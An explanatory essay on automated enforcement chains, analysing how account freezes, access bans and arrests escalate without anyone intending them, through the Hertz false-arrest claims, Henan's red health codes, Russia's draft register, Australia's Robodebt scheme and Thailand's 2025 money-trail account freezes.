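# Automated decisions that trigger physical enforcement: how account freezes, access bans and interdiction can escalate without anyone intending it

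## What an automated enforcement chain is

An automated enforcement chain is a series of systems in which the output of one automatically triggers, or strongly prompts, a restriction or use of force by the next. Each system or person that receives a signal and passes on a decision or action is a link. Banks, landlords, border agencies, police forces and armed forces all run such links. A mistake in one organisation can lead to coercion by another, even though nobody in the chain chose that result.

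The false-arrest cases against Hertz, the American car-rental company, are an example of such a chain built from ordinary technology. The claimants said that Hertz had reported them to the police as car thieves and that police had then arrested them, often at gunpoint, according to court papers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Hertz to settle most false-arrest claims for $168 million*. In December 2022 Hertz (2022) announced that it would pay about $168 million, or roughly $460,000 a claim, to settle 364 claims over its vehicle theft reports, more than 95% of those then pending.

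*Hertz will pay $168 million to customers it falsely accused*, from the public radio station WYSU, describes several ways this happened. Many customers called to extend a rental, but the extension never showed up properly in Hertz's computers. In other cases Hertz reported a car stolen and later rented it out without withdrawing the report, so the next customer drove away in a car that police were looking for. Sometimes Hertz linked a stolen car to the wrong customer. A woman in Florida said she had extended her rental four times and had text messages from a Hertz employee about her plans to return the car. She spent 37 days in jail and missed her nursing-school graduation. A Mississippi man said he had returned his car and paid in full, but Hertz never told the prosecutors. He missed a hearing and spent more than six months in jail. These accounts come from the claimants' lawsuits, and the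 settlement closed the pending claims without a verdict.

Hertz admitted much less. In April 2022 its new chief executive, Stephen Scherr, said on television that Hertz had reported some cars stolen and rescinded the reports when it found the cars. In certain cases, he said, a car was rented out again but the report "wasn't in fact rescinded, so the customer was accused". According to CBS News' *Hertz CEO promises to "do right" by customers after false theft reports*, this was his first admission that some customers had been wrongly accused; the company had earlier called the claims "meritless". Scherr denied that the problem was systemic. He said it affected several hundred customers, compared with 15 million transactions a year, while the claimants' lawyers put the number at about 8,000, as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. The settlement did not resolve which figure is more accurate,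 and its announcement contains no admission of fault.

Other accusations against Hertz remain allegations. Hertz's *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2025), filed in a later dispute with its insurers, describes claims about W7-02, its internal policy on theft reports. The claimants said the policy made staff tell police that a customer had not paid when Hertz had not yet sent the bill. According to the brief, Hertz "vigorously denied" the claims. A lawyer for some of the customers also accused the company of deleting rental extensions and backdating the due date when a payment failed, without telling the renter. If that is right, an unpaid bill could be recorded as a theft. Hertz replied that the vast majority of claimants were weeks or months overdue and had stopped communicating, and that it generally spent about 63 days trying to recover a car before going to the police.

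### The parts of a chain

Any enforcement chain has a trigger, the event that opens a case. For Hertz, the trigger was usually a due date that passed with no car on the lot and no extension on file. This could happen without any wrongdoing, for example if a card payment failed or a clerk forgot to save a change.

The next link is a record that later links rely on. It generally contains less than the people involved know. The Florida customer and the employee who texted her both knew about her plans, but according to her, the theft report included none of this.

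The record then passes to another body, which usually has powers that the sender lacks. Hertz, for example, cannot arrest anyone, but the police can. Police forces set conditions for accepting such a report. The Phoenix Police Department's *Failure to Return Rental Vehicle* form states that officers cannot list a car as stolen unless the rental contract told the customer that the company would report it 72 hours after the due time, and that the offence is a felony. Guidance from the City of San Diego requires the company to document every payment and every spoken or written extension, including who granted it. These checks are sensible, but they rely on the company's own paperwork. If an extension never reached Hertz's system, an honest employee could complete every line of the form and still send the police a false report.

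The physical action follows, sometimes far away and much later. In April 2016, after a collision, Dethaniel Henry rented a car in Joplin, Missouri, and his insurer paid. He extended the rental twice. On 30 June, police in Virginia Beach, Virginia, detained him and his wife and grandson, according to the *Appellees’ Omnibus Answering Brief* (2025), which Swiss Re and Navigators, two of Hertz's insurers, filed on behalf of the whole group.

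Last, a chain needs a route for correction, so that everyone who acted on the record learns of later discoveries. This seems to have been the weakest part of the Hertz chain. Reports to the police had a form and a legal standard behind them, but it is much less clear how corrections reached the police. Fox Business, in *Hertz false arrests*, repeated a statement Hertz had given to the Philadelphia Inquirer that the company had "no mechanism to withdraw a criminal referral". A spokesperson explained that police tend to stop believing a company that retracts its reports. The statement is hard to reconcile with Scherr's account, in which Hertz did rescind reports but the rescission failed to register. US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2022) wrote to Scherr asking how Hertz withdrew a report and, if it had no process for doing so, why not.

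People were involved at most of these links. Policy W7-02 required staff to look into a missing or overdue car and complete a checklist before Hertz filed a theft report, though the claimants alleged that Hertz systematically failed to complete it. Police officers made the arrests. The Hertz cases are therefore evidence about what happens when organisations act on each other's records, but they provide little evidence about what a fully automatic version would do. It might skip fewer steps of the checklist, but it would have no employee who remembered the text messages.

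Hertz and its insurers also went to court over whether a chain like this counts as one failure or hundreds. Hertz had to bear the first $10 million of loss from each "occurrence", and no single claim came near that sum. It therefore argued that all the claims arose from one occurrence, its theft-reporting practices. The insurers, who counted 388 settled claims, answered that the cases had little in common. Arinthia Holmes, a ride-share driver in Georgia, spent ten days in jail and accepted a plea deal. Drew Arvary had never rented a car, but someone else had used his name and Hertz had not checked the renter's identification. The trial court sided with the insurers, citing the "intervening acts and distinct circumstances" around each arrest. The Delaware Supreme Court (2025) affirmed the judgment, which probably leaves Hertz without cover for the $168 million, as Bloomberg Law's *Delaware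 Top Court Deals Blow to Hertz in Insurance Dispute* (2025) explained. The ruling turned on the wording of insurance policies, so it does not settle how to judge causes in general, but it shows how easily a shared fault can be overlooked when each case involves a different police officer and town.

### What a chain can do, and how much of it runs by itself

The enforcement at the end of a chain takes one of three forms. A financial restriction is a freeze, block or closure that stops someone from holding, moving or receiving money; the account freeze is the usual example. An access restriction denies entry, travel, a service, an identity or the use of a device, as when a lender disables a car remotely. Interdiction means physically stopping a person, vehicle, vessel or aircraft, by force if necessary. It includes both making a roadside stop after a licence plate alert and firing an air-defence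 missile. One case can pass through more than one of these forms. According to the claimants, a small financial matter such as a failed card payment on a rental could end in an interdiction.

Automation comes in degrees too. At the low end, a system raises an alert that a person may ignore. Further up, it proposes an action and waits for approval, or announces an action and goes ahead unless someone objects in time. At the top, it acts with no person involved. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a well-known ten-level scale of this kind in 1978. At the tenth level, the computer decides everything and ignores the human. Writers on weapons often use fewer categories. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes supervised autonomy, where a system performs its task under human supervision, from full autonomy, where it runs for a period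 without any.

Each label describes a single link, so a chain can contain links with different labels. The labels also describe what a person is allowed to do, which may differ a lot from what the person does. An officer whose screen flags a car as stolen is formally free to drive on, but few would, and it is not obvious that they should. The definition of an enforcement chain therefore includes outputs that "strongly prompt" the next step as well as those that cause it automatically.

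Three terms describe how such links go wrong. A false match is an alert about the wrong person or object, or about one that nobody should be seeking. A camera can read the plate of a re-rented Hertz car correctly and still produce a false match because the list it checks is wrong.

The base rate is the share of real targets among everything a system checks. When it is low, even an accurate system produces mostly false alerts. Hertz has said it reports about 3,500 of its 25 million yearly rentals as stolen, or 0.014%. Even if all of those were real thefts, a screening program that caught every one and wrongly flagged just one honest rental in a thousand would flag 3,500 thefts and about 25,000 honest rentals. Roughly seven in eight flags would be wrong.

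Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Horowitz and colleagues worry about its most dangerous form, in which operators of a nuclear warning system defer to the system during a crisis instead of using their own judgment.

### Tight coupling and normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the standard account of why errors spread in some systems and die out in others. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, sorts systems by two properties.

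Perrow classified systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, the parts interact in a sequence that everyone can see and expect. In a complex system, they affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and that operators cannot readily observe. A tightly coupled system has so little slack that one event causes the next before anyone can step in, while a loosely coupled system leaves time to wait, try another way or improvise. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly linear, and a university is complex but loosely coupled. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow's central claim was that serious accidents are normal in such systems. He meant that accidents follow from how the system is built, not that they are frequent. Sooner or later some small failures will combine in a way that nobody foresaw,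 and the result will spread faster than the operators can work out what is going on.

On this view, extra safety devices help less than one would hope because each adds new interactions and new signals to misread. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open while a control-room light suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the command to close had been sent. In Scherr's account of the rescinded theft reports, one organisation similarly treated the matter as closed, though nothing confirmed that the other had closed it.

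The interactions in the Hertz case look complex in Perrow's sense. A theft report and a new rental contract can each be routine, but they are dangerous when both are open on the same car, in the files of two organisations. The coupling fits the theory less well. By Hertz's account, about two months normally passed before it called the police, which is plenty of slack. But slack only helps if someone uses it to check the right thing, and sending a customer repeated messages will not reveal that the company has lost the record of her rental extension. The coupling became tight only at the end, when an officer with a drawn gun had to decide within moments what to believe.

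Perrow's scheme is also limited as a way to predict accidents. There is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, so analysts may be tempted to find both in a system after it has had an accident. A rival school, which studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, argued that disciplined organisations can run complex, tightly coupled systems for long periods with very few serious accidents. The theory is most useful for directing designers' attention to connections that cross organisational boundaries and to steps where nobody has time to object.

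### Why institutions connect these systems anyway

There are good reasons to automate enforcement, starting with speed. A thief can move stolen money through several accounts in minutes, and a stolen car can be in another state by evening. A warning held for a clerk to review the next morning may be useless. In air defence, there may be only seconds to respond. Horowitz and colleagues add that faster processing can leave people more time to think. In a nuclear crisis, for example, automated information handling may give leaders extra minutes to decide.

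Institutions also want to treat similar cases alike. A fixed rule does not favour a clerk's friends or punish a customer for annoying someone. Horowitz and colleagues note that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer and more reliable, and that rule-based systems often do well in predictable settings and badly in novel ones. But automation also repeats errors consistently. The Hertz claimants alleged that the false statement about payment appeared in virtually all of the company's theft reports, too many for one careless employee to have produced.

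Cost is another reason to connect these systems. A company with millions of rentals a year cannot assign an investigator to every late return, and most late returns need none. Connecting its records to those of the police lets it use a power that it could never afford to build and would have no right to exercise itself. The organisation that makes the connection saves money, while much of the harm from an error falls on someone else. Hertz bore the loss when a thief kept a car, but the customer went to jail when a report was wrong, and for years Hertz paid little for that.

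## What counts as escalation without human intent

A harsh result at the end of an enforcement chain can come about in several ways. An official may have wanted it, a parliament may have voted for it, or a machine may have broken. It can also build up over several links without anybody deciding on it, and only this last kind is unintended escalation. The definition has two conditions:

- Coercion rises in severity, reach or duration as a case passes along an enforcement chain.
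- No accountable person either chose that level of coercion for the case or approved a rule with that result in view.

Severity is how much a restriction takes away, reach is how many people or parts of a life it covers, and duration is how long it lasts. A rise in any of them meets the first condition. The second condition needs more care, because people make decisions throughout most chains.

An accountable person is anyone who holds a post at some link in the chain and has to answer for how they use it. That includes an official who exceeds his powers but excludes an outsider, such as the impostor who rented a Hertz car in another man's name. The impostor started the chain, but no accountable person chose to pursue the wrong man.

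A police officer who points a gun at the driver of a car on a stolen-vehicle list is choosing to stop a car thief, but the driver may be a customer with a valid rental. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. Oedipus meant to marry the queen of Thebes, but he did not mean to marry his mother because he didn't know the queen was his mother. So somebody "chose that level for the case" only if they chose it for the person's real situation, knowing the facts that mattered.

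A rule's author has a result "in view" when the result is the rule's purpose or a means to that purpose. Expecting some mistakes is not enough. This reading is narrow and may look too kind to institutions, but every bank, court and police force expects to make some mistakes. If expecting them amounted to approving them, hardly any wrongful freeze or arrest would count as unintended, and the word would no longer help tell cases apart.

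### Red codes in Henan

In April 2022 several small rural banks in Henan, a province in central China, stopped letting customers withdraw their money. Depositors began travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand it back. China was then controlling COVID-19 with colour-coded health passes on people's phones. People with a green code could enter public places, while those with a red code, which meant infection or possible infection, had to quarantine and could not freely enter venues or use transport. In June many depositors found that their codes had turned red, though they said they had followed the local epidemic rules.

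The city's discipline inspectors published their findings within a week of announcing an investigation. According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, they found that Feng Xianbin, who ran the social governance department of Zhengzhou's epidemic command centre, had made the decision with his deputy, Zhang Linlin. Two other officials and a manager at a data company carried it out, turning 1,317 depositors' health codes red. Of these depositors, 446 had arrived in Henan and scanned a venue code, while 871 were outside the province. Feng lost his Party and government posts, Zhang was demoted, and the other three received demerits. The official statement, as quoted in a Reuters report carried by Asia Financial, accused Feng and Zhang of having "decided without authorisation" to stop the depositors from travelling to Zhengzhou.

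The case easily meets the first condition, since a dispute with a bank ended in confinement. It fails the second because two accountable people chose that restriction for those depositors, knowing that they were not an infection risk. The officials' lack of authority makes this an abuse of power, but the act was still deliberate. This is misuse of a coupling, because the officials exploited a connection between a health database and every station entrance to restrict the depositors without a court order or police.

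Yicai Global's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* reported that the codes changed again the following month, after the punishments, for no known reason. This case is harder to classify. It was misuse again if somebody gave a new order, but a restriction outlasting its reason if an old entry had stayed on a list that nobody cleared. The depositor's phone would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require finding out what the people behind the system did and knew, which a log of its outputs would not show.

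### Russia's draft register

Russia's electronic draft register has consequences at least as severe, but legislators specified them in advance. Under a 2023 law, a summons that does not reach a man on paper or electronically still counts as served seven days after its entry in the register, according to the state news agency TASS. The European Union Agency for Asylum reports in *Delivery of conscription summonses* that a conscript may not leave Russia from the day the summons enters the register, and that if he fails to appear within 20 days of the date on the summons, he also loses the right to drive, borrow money, register property or vehicles, or set up as a sole trader.

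An order by Russia's Interior Ministry (МВД России, 2023) sets out how driving bans reach the traffic police. Within 24 hours after the decision arrives, either an official enters the ban in the police database or it arrives there automatically. Decisions to cancel a ban are recorded in the same two ways. But when a regional draft commission overturns a ban, the order provides only for manual entry by an official.

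Authorities have activated this chain in stages. In October 2025 a lawyer told the EU agency that the travel ban was the main measure in use and that the others were not yet operating. The first known package of bans came to light in early 2026, according to Ракурс's *У Росії ухилянтів почали обмежувати в правах через повістки*, which cited the Russian outlet Meduza. A conscript in Kaliningrad had ignored a summons to update his details, and after 20 days he automatically received five bans. The credit ban was not among them, and the state had not yet arranged for private banks to take part.

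The register went into full operation in March 2026. Between 18 and 31 August, 73 conscripts who had tried to leave the country contacted the rights project Idite Lesom, and 23 of them had failed to get out, according to УНН's *В России начали ограничивать выезд запасников за границу по решениям военкоматов*. People in trouble are more likely to contact such a group, so these figures don't show how often conscripts in general are refused. By autumn, dozens of people were reporting restrictions to another rights group in a single morning, according to Klerk.ru's *Военкоматы стали чаще вводить ограничения за неявку по электронным повесткам* (2026), but this is a user's blog post and so weaker evidence. It remains unclear whether banks now refuse loans because of the register.

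The government has since extended the design. In August 2026 President Putin signed laws against people abroad who evade punishment for crimes or for offences such as discrediting the armed forces. Российская газета's *Путин ввел ограничения для скрывающихся за рубежом нарушителей. Какие меры предлагаются?* (2026) lists a freeze on money and property and a driving ban among the measures, but the draft law does not provide for blocking bank accounts.

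Five bans are a severe penalty for failing to update one's details, but lawmakers wanted that pressure and listed each ban in the law. When the bans fall on a man who ignores his summons, the policy is harsh but working as designed. People can object to its harshness, but calling the result an accident would excuse the lawmakers who chose it.

On 2 September 2026, passport officers at Krasnodar airport held a 24-year-old reservist for almost an hour and then gave him a notice barring him from leaving Russia. The Insider's *Военкомат впервые ограничил выезд из России запаснику из-за статуса «не явился»* explains that the register listed him as having failed to answer a summons in November 2025. He says he did answer it, and that staff pasted a mobilisation order into his military papers during that visit. If he is right, a restriction that the law deliberately imposes on people who ignore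 a summons was applied to someone who had answered one. According to Klerk.ru, the law requires a military commissar to sign such restrictions electronically. On the reservist's account, the escalation was unintended if the commissar trusted the register, but it was misuse if he knew the entry was wrong and signed anyway.

The same blog post describes a simple malfunction. Another reservist received a notice of restrictions, but when he checked, he found that the commission had made no such decision and his driving licence was still valid. Nothing happened because no later system acted on the notice. A malfunction starts unintended escalation only when other systems, all working correctly, act on the error as if it were true.

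### How coercion rises when nobody raises it

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments, ran from 2015 to 2019 and illustrates several of the mechanisms. A Royal Commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government's reply, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, opens with those words. The commission's overview, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), explains the method. The Department of Human Services took the income that employers had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly over the fortnights of the employment period, often a whole year. It compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight on benefit. If the person did not explain the difference,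 the system raised a debt.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then spends 13 fortnights on benefit, correctly declaring no income each time. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000.

In the first mechanism, **each link acts more severely than the evidence warrants**. Let p be the probability that a person owes the money, G the good done by acting against someone who does, and H the harm done by acting against someone who does not. Acting is worthwhile only if pG > (1 − p)H, or equivalently p > H / (G + H). A letter asking for payslips does little harm, so a modest p is enough. If a wrongful debt does three times as much harm as a rightful one does good, p must exceed 75%. Harsher coercion raises H and therefore the required p, but p itself doesn't change unless somebody collects more evidence. The next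 link often receives only a flag, without the probability.

Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches with tax data a year. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the mismatch itself could produce a debt, sometimes with a 10% penalty. Deductions from current benefits, debt collectors or the loss of a tax refund could follow, even though nobody had learned anything new about what the person earned in a given fortnight.

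Second, **the restriction spreads to connected people**. Police in Virginia detained a Hertz customer's wife and grandson along with him, and Thai account freezes have caught traders who had merely received a payment. The spread can be fast. If each restricted account has 50 others connected to it and the rule catches 4% of those, one freeze leads to two more in the first round, four in the second and eight in the third. If each freeze leads to fewer than one more on average, the spread dies out. Reach here counts only people under a restriction, so the suffering of a child whose mother repays a false debt counts as added harm rather than added reach.

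Third, **a reaction to enforcement is treated as new grounds for suspicion**. Robodebt sent letters to the addresses on file, but some of the debts were years old and people had moved. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. The system averaged the income of the rest and raised debts against them. Silence is evidence of a debt only if people who owe money are more likely to be silent than people who don't, and it is very weak evidence when most people are silent and many never saw the letter. Some people who did respond were charged too. They logged on and confirmed their yearly total, which was correct, without any warning that the system would then average it and charge them. Something similar could happen in banking, where a customer who moves her money after one freeze may look like a launderer to the next bank.

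Fourth, **the restriction outlasts its reason**. Usually one office resolves the matter while another keeps enforcing the restriction, as when Hertz recovered cars that police still listed as stolen. In Russia, people who ask for the removal of draft restrictions reportedly wait one or two weeks. The Interior Ministry gives its officials only a day to lift a driving ban once they learn of the cancellation, so most of the wait presumably comes before then. An innocent man can stay banned from driving without anyone deciding that he should, because the officials who would lift the ban have not yet been told to.

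### What officials knew about Robodebt

Officials had a warning before Robodebt started, so it is hard to call the scheme unintended. In November 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to an account of the Royal Commission's report in LSJ, an Australian legal journal. There is no evidence that this advice reached the Department of Human Services at the time. But in February 2015 a minute to two ministers recorded the Social Services view that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed it and agreed that the departments should work on the change. By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet included the claim that no new law was necessary and left out averaging. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

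The scheme then continued after public criticism, a pause and an Ombudsman's inquiry. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that aspects of averaging were unlawful. That November the government stopped raising debts based only on averages, and in 2020 it decided to reduce the averaged debts to zero, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. By then the scheme had recovered hundreds of millions of dollars, as SBS's *Legal advice showed the robodebt scheme needed changes to proceed* reported.

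The Royal Commission referred six people for possible corruption. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had acted corruptly. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, knew and intended that averaging would be central to the scheme, but told Social Services officers that it would not be part of it. Serena Wilson, a Social Services official, misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigation found that the other four, including Morrison, had not acted corruptly. The Royal Commission had suggested that Morrison either knew that the Cabinet proposal was misleading or dishonestly avoided asking. *Operation Myrtleford* rejected this because his portfolio had 51 proposals in that budget round and he had relied on his department's assurance that no legislation was needed. It agreed that there had been serious maladministration,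 but held that this is not the same as corruption.

Whether Robodebt fits the definition depends on whether one considers the averaging or the false debts it produced. Withnell intended the averaging, so the method was a policy, adopted partly through deceit. But no inquiry found that anyone aimed to take money from people who owed nothing, and the proposal that ministers approved did not mention averaging. The false debts therefore seem to count as unintended escalation, although a deliberate lie helped cause them.

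There is a serious argument against this reading. The proposal promised gross savings of A$1.1 billion, but the Royal Commission thought earlier reviews had probably already recovered most of the genuine overpayments from the years at issue. If the savings could only come from false debts, anyone who understood this and went ahead intended those debts as a means to the savings. Nobody has shown that an official worked this out. A document proving that one did would put Robodebt's false debts outside the definition.

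### Intending, foreseeing and neglecting

Critics may fairly object that the phrase "without intent" gives an institution with a high error rate a convenient excuse. Robodebt's designers had 866,857 possible overpayments to process. If just 1% of the resulting debts had been false, nearly 8,700 people would have been wrongly charged. A manager who knows such a figure can be practically certain that there will be victims, even without knowing who they will be.

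In 1789, Jeremy Bentham called a consequence directly intentional if the prospect of it helped move the person to act, and obliquely intentional if the person foresaw it but was not moved by it. One test of direct intention is whether the plan would have failed without the harm. In Henan it would have, because depositors with green codes could have travelled to Zhengzhou. The manager with the 1% error rate would be delighted if the errors disappeared, so he foresees the harm without intending it. Somebody who neglects a harm does not foresee it, but would have done so with reasonable care.

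Justice Bernard Murphy put most of Robodebt's leadership in this last position when he dealt with the victims' class action in 2021. In a passage quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, he wrote that ministers and senior officials "should have known" that averaging was an unreliable basis for debts. It was well known that many people on benefits do casual or irregular work. But he saw little evidence that the ministers and officials "actually knew" the scheme was unlawful.

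These categories do not rank people by blame. A foreseen harm can be nearly as bad as an intended one if it is large and easy to prevent. It can also be excusable, as when a bank has no better way to stop a fraud, tells customers how to object and quickly repairs its mistakes. Neglect can also be serious. According to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*, a government taskforce found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times over Robodebt. Kathryn Campbell, one of the four cleared of corruption, was responsible for 12 of the breaches, none of which required proof that she wished to hurt anyone. They included failing to make sure that anyone sought legal advice.

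If knowledge increases blame, institutions have a reason not to measure their errors. Human Services rolled out Robodebt's online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the earlier pilots. An organisation that applies a rule to hundreds of thousands of people has a duty to find out how often the rule is wrong, so its ignorance should be treated as a fault rather than a defence. Once complaints arrive, a harm that nobody foresaw in the first month has become a foreseen one, and whoever then renews the rule unchanged has to justify the errors that follow.

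Calling an escalation unintended therefore describes how it happened but doesn't settle how much blame anyone deserves, and legal liability has its own tests. The label matters more for prevention. Zhengzhou's authorities could at least dismiss the man who ordered the red codes. When nobody ordered the result, replacing the staff will not prevent the next case, because honest and careful people can produce the same result by applying the same rules to the same records.

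## How an account freeze spreads to people who did nothing

Money-trail freezing means restricting accounts because stolen money has passed through them. It usually starts when a fraud victim calls a hotline or files a report online. The report identifies the account that received the payment, and its bank freezes it. By then the money has often moved on, so investigators or software list the accounts it went to, and the banks restrict those too. They repeat this with the next accounts until the trail ends or a rule requires them to stop.

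The first receiving account is often a mule account, which criminals use to collect stolen money and pass it on. Its owner may have sold it to them or been tricked into lending it. Payments further along the trail are weaker evidence that the recipient was involved in the fraud. A thief who buys a refrigerator pays the shop as any customer would, and the shop then pays its supplier and its staff. Every record in this chain can be accurate, unlike the theft reports in the Hertz cases. The mistake is to infer from an accurate payment record that the recipient had something to do with the fraud.

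### Thailand in September 2025

Thai police and banks had been tracing fraud money in this way for some time before they widened the search in 2025. Daranee Saeju, an assistant governor of the Bank of Thailand, the central bank, acknowledged that the wider search had led to more suspensions, according to The Nation Thailand's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday* (2025). In Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025), she said the search was widened because victims take about 20 hours on average to realise they have been cheated and report it, which gives criminals plenty of time to move the money and buy things with it.

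The head of the cybercrime police said that scammers were increasingly buying goods from unsuspecting online vendors and reselling them for cash, according to The Phuket News' *More bank accounts may be frozen* (2025). Those purchases put honest shops in the money trail. In another case, scammers sent 100,000 baht to a child's account, pretending it was a mistake, and persuaded the child to forward it. The account was then frozen. Some vendors did collude by staging fake sales for a commission, and their bank records might look much like an honest shop's. Banks also had their own rules for automatically freezing accounts that suddenly received large sums from unusual sources, and a seller of electrical appliances could trigger one with a day of strong sales.

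The freezes also disrupted trade for many people whose accounts no bank had touched. Over the weekend of 13 and 14 September, many people complained on social media and queued at cash machines. A satay vendor in Nakhon Ratchasima and a chicken-rice shop in Chanthaburi put up signs refusing bank transfers. Market vendors in Surin were worried but kept accepting them because most of their customers no longer carried cash. The Bank of Thailand later attributed that month's unusual cash withdrawals to fear of the freezes and said payment habits were back to normal by October, according to Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026).

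Muchai's *Thailand citizens find bank accounts frozen overnight* reports that banks restricted up to three million accounts, a figure it attributes to the cybercrime police and local media. The official count is far lower. Banks suspended about 10,000 accounts between 7 and 11 September, according to The Nation Thailand's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025), and Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* (2025) gives the same figure as the weekly average for the month. At that rate, three million suspensions would take nearly six years, so they can't be a single wave if the official figures are even roughly right. The three million could be a cumulative total over several years, but I would not rely on it even as that, because the claim is second-hand and gives no starting date. Authorities also said that the 10,000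 was no significant increase, which is hard to reconcile with the central bank's statement that wider tracing had caught more people.

Officials also disputed that these were freezes. Wisit Wisitsora-at, the top civil servant at the digital ministry, said that banks were holding only the sum that had come from a suspect account and that customers could still use the rest. The Nation Thailand's *DES explains money trail suspension, not account seizure* (2025) gives the legal basis as sections 6 and 7 of a 2025 royal decree on technology crime, and adds that freezing a whole account requires a formal seizure order. But dozens of account holders said they were locked out entirely, and some said their banks had told them to wait weeks for a central office to review the case, according to The Phuket Express' *Thai banks and central bank hold urgent meeting* (2025).

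Both sides may be partly right. Daranee said police sometimes ordered a bank to hold more than the account contained, so the account showed a negative balance. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 baht of traced money and spends 9,000 on stock before the order arrives. A hold of 10,000 baht on the remaining 1,000 leaves the shop at minus 9,000, and the hold may absorb the money from its next sales. The shopkeeper then can't use the account, even though the bank has held only the traced sum. The banks' own automatic freezes probably explain some of the other complaints. A separate malfunction on 1 September, when some banks failed to update the day's transactions, had already caused some customers to see wrong balances.

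On 15 September the central bank and the Thai Bankers' Association announced new guidelines. Banks would release innocent people's accounts within four hours to one working day, instead of three to seven days. Staff would review cases in three rounds a day, starting with merchants and accounts holding 100 to 500 baht. Banks would notify customers by text message or banking app on the night of a suspension. If police found no new evidence within seven days, the hold would lapse. The four-hour target applied only if customers contacted their bank and reviewers then cleared them, though the central bank also promised a system that would release innocent people's accounts without a complaint.

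Clearing people proved difficult. A review of just over 100 cases on 14 September released only 11 accounts. The Nation Thailand reported that most of the others had a direct link to the fraudulent money trail, but so does an honest shop that a scammer has paid. Daranee, quoted in Pattaya Mail, instead blamed the low number on "verification limitations". Of more than 1,300 people who asked the national anti-scam hotline for a release, only 300 supplied the necessary details, and officials unlocked about a tenth of those. These figures count the people who quickly proved their innocence, and the number who were innocent may be much larger.

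In August 2026 the government moved towards restricting people as well as particular sums of money. Thairath's *Government Advances Crackdown on Mule Accounts to Expedite Victims Refunds* (2026) describes draft criteria under which, once officials identify the owner of a mule account, every bank would suspend all of that person's accounts, including cash-machine and online access. The person would also go on a blacklist and be unable to open new accounts. Banks would freeze high-risk accounts before a victim reports a crime. Separate regulations, due to take effect on 12 August, let victims claim refunds through the Anti-Money Laundering Office without waiting for a court order.

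Acting before the report would help close the 20-hour gap. It would also make a false match much more harmful, because someone whom officials wrongly label a mule could no longer use an account at another bank. (Lists of names can also produce errors, as in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, an American case about consumers wrongly matched to a sanctions list.) A government spokeswoman accepted that the measures might affect innocent people. She said they could call the hotline to verify their identity, and the bank would then review the case promptly.

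### How far a freeze can spread

Widening a search by one layer can greatly increase the number of accounts it reaches. Suppose each account pays five others and no two accounts pay the same one. Tracing three layers beyond the first receiving account reaches 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 accounts. A fourth layer adds 625, for a total of 780. With k payees per account and d layers, the total is k + k² + … + kᵈ.

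Banks restrict only some payees. If an account has k payees and a freeze passes to each with probability q, each freeze causes kq new ones on average. With five payees and q = 0.1, that is 0.5, so the expected number of further freezes is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which never exceeds one. At q = 0.2, each freeze causes one more on average, and above that the expected number of new freezes grows with every layer of payees.

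| Probability of passing to each payee | New freezes per freeze | Expected total after 3 layers | After 4 layers | After 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 7 | 12 | 170 |
| 1 | 5 | 155 | 780 | 12.2 million |

A limit on depth therefore prevents many freezes when the spread is growing and almost none when it is dying out. An agency may not know which situation it is in, so a limit is a useful precaution with little downside. The average can also be misleading, because a wholesaler that pays 500 accounts would pass on 50 freezes at q = 0.1 even if the typical account passes on fewer than one. Real payment networks overlap, so the true totals in the bottom row would be smaller.

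Holding only the traced sum reduces the harm in a different way, by locking up less money in each account. Suppose a thief steals 10,000 baht and the 155 accounts contain 40,000 baht each. Freezing the accounts completely locks up 6.2 million baht. If the banks instead divide the stolen sum along the trail and hold each stolen baht once, they lock up at most 10,000 baht, or about 65 baht per account. The same 155 people may still get a worrying message from their bank, but they can pay their rent. If the banks hold the full 10,000 baht in every account, the total is 1.55 million baht, and small accounts go negative, as some did in Thailand.

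Depth also affects how likely the next person is to be guilty. Suppose that half of all payments from accomplices go to other accomplices, while honest people pay only honest people. After three payments, one recipient in eight is an accomplice, and after ten, fewer than one in a thousand. The case for deep tracing is that professional launderers use long strings of mule accounts. If 90% of accomplices' payments go to other accomplices, about 35% of recipients are still accomplices after ten payments. The sensible depth therefore depends on how thieves move money, which an agency could estimate from cases it has solved.

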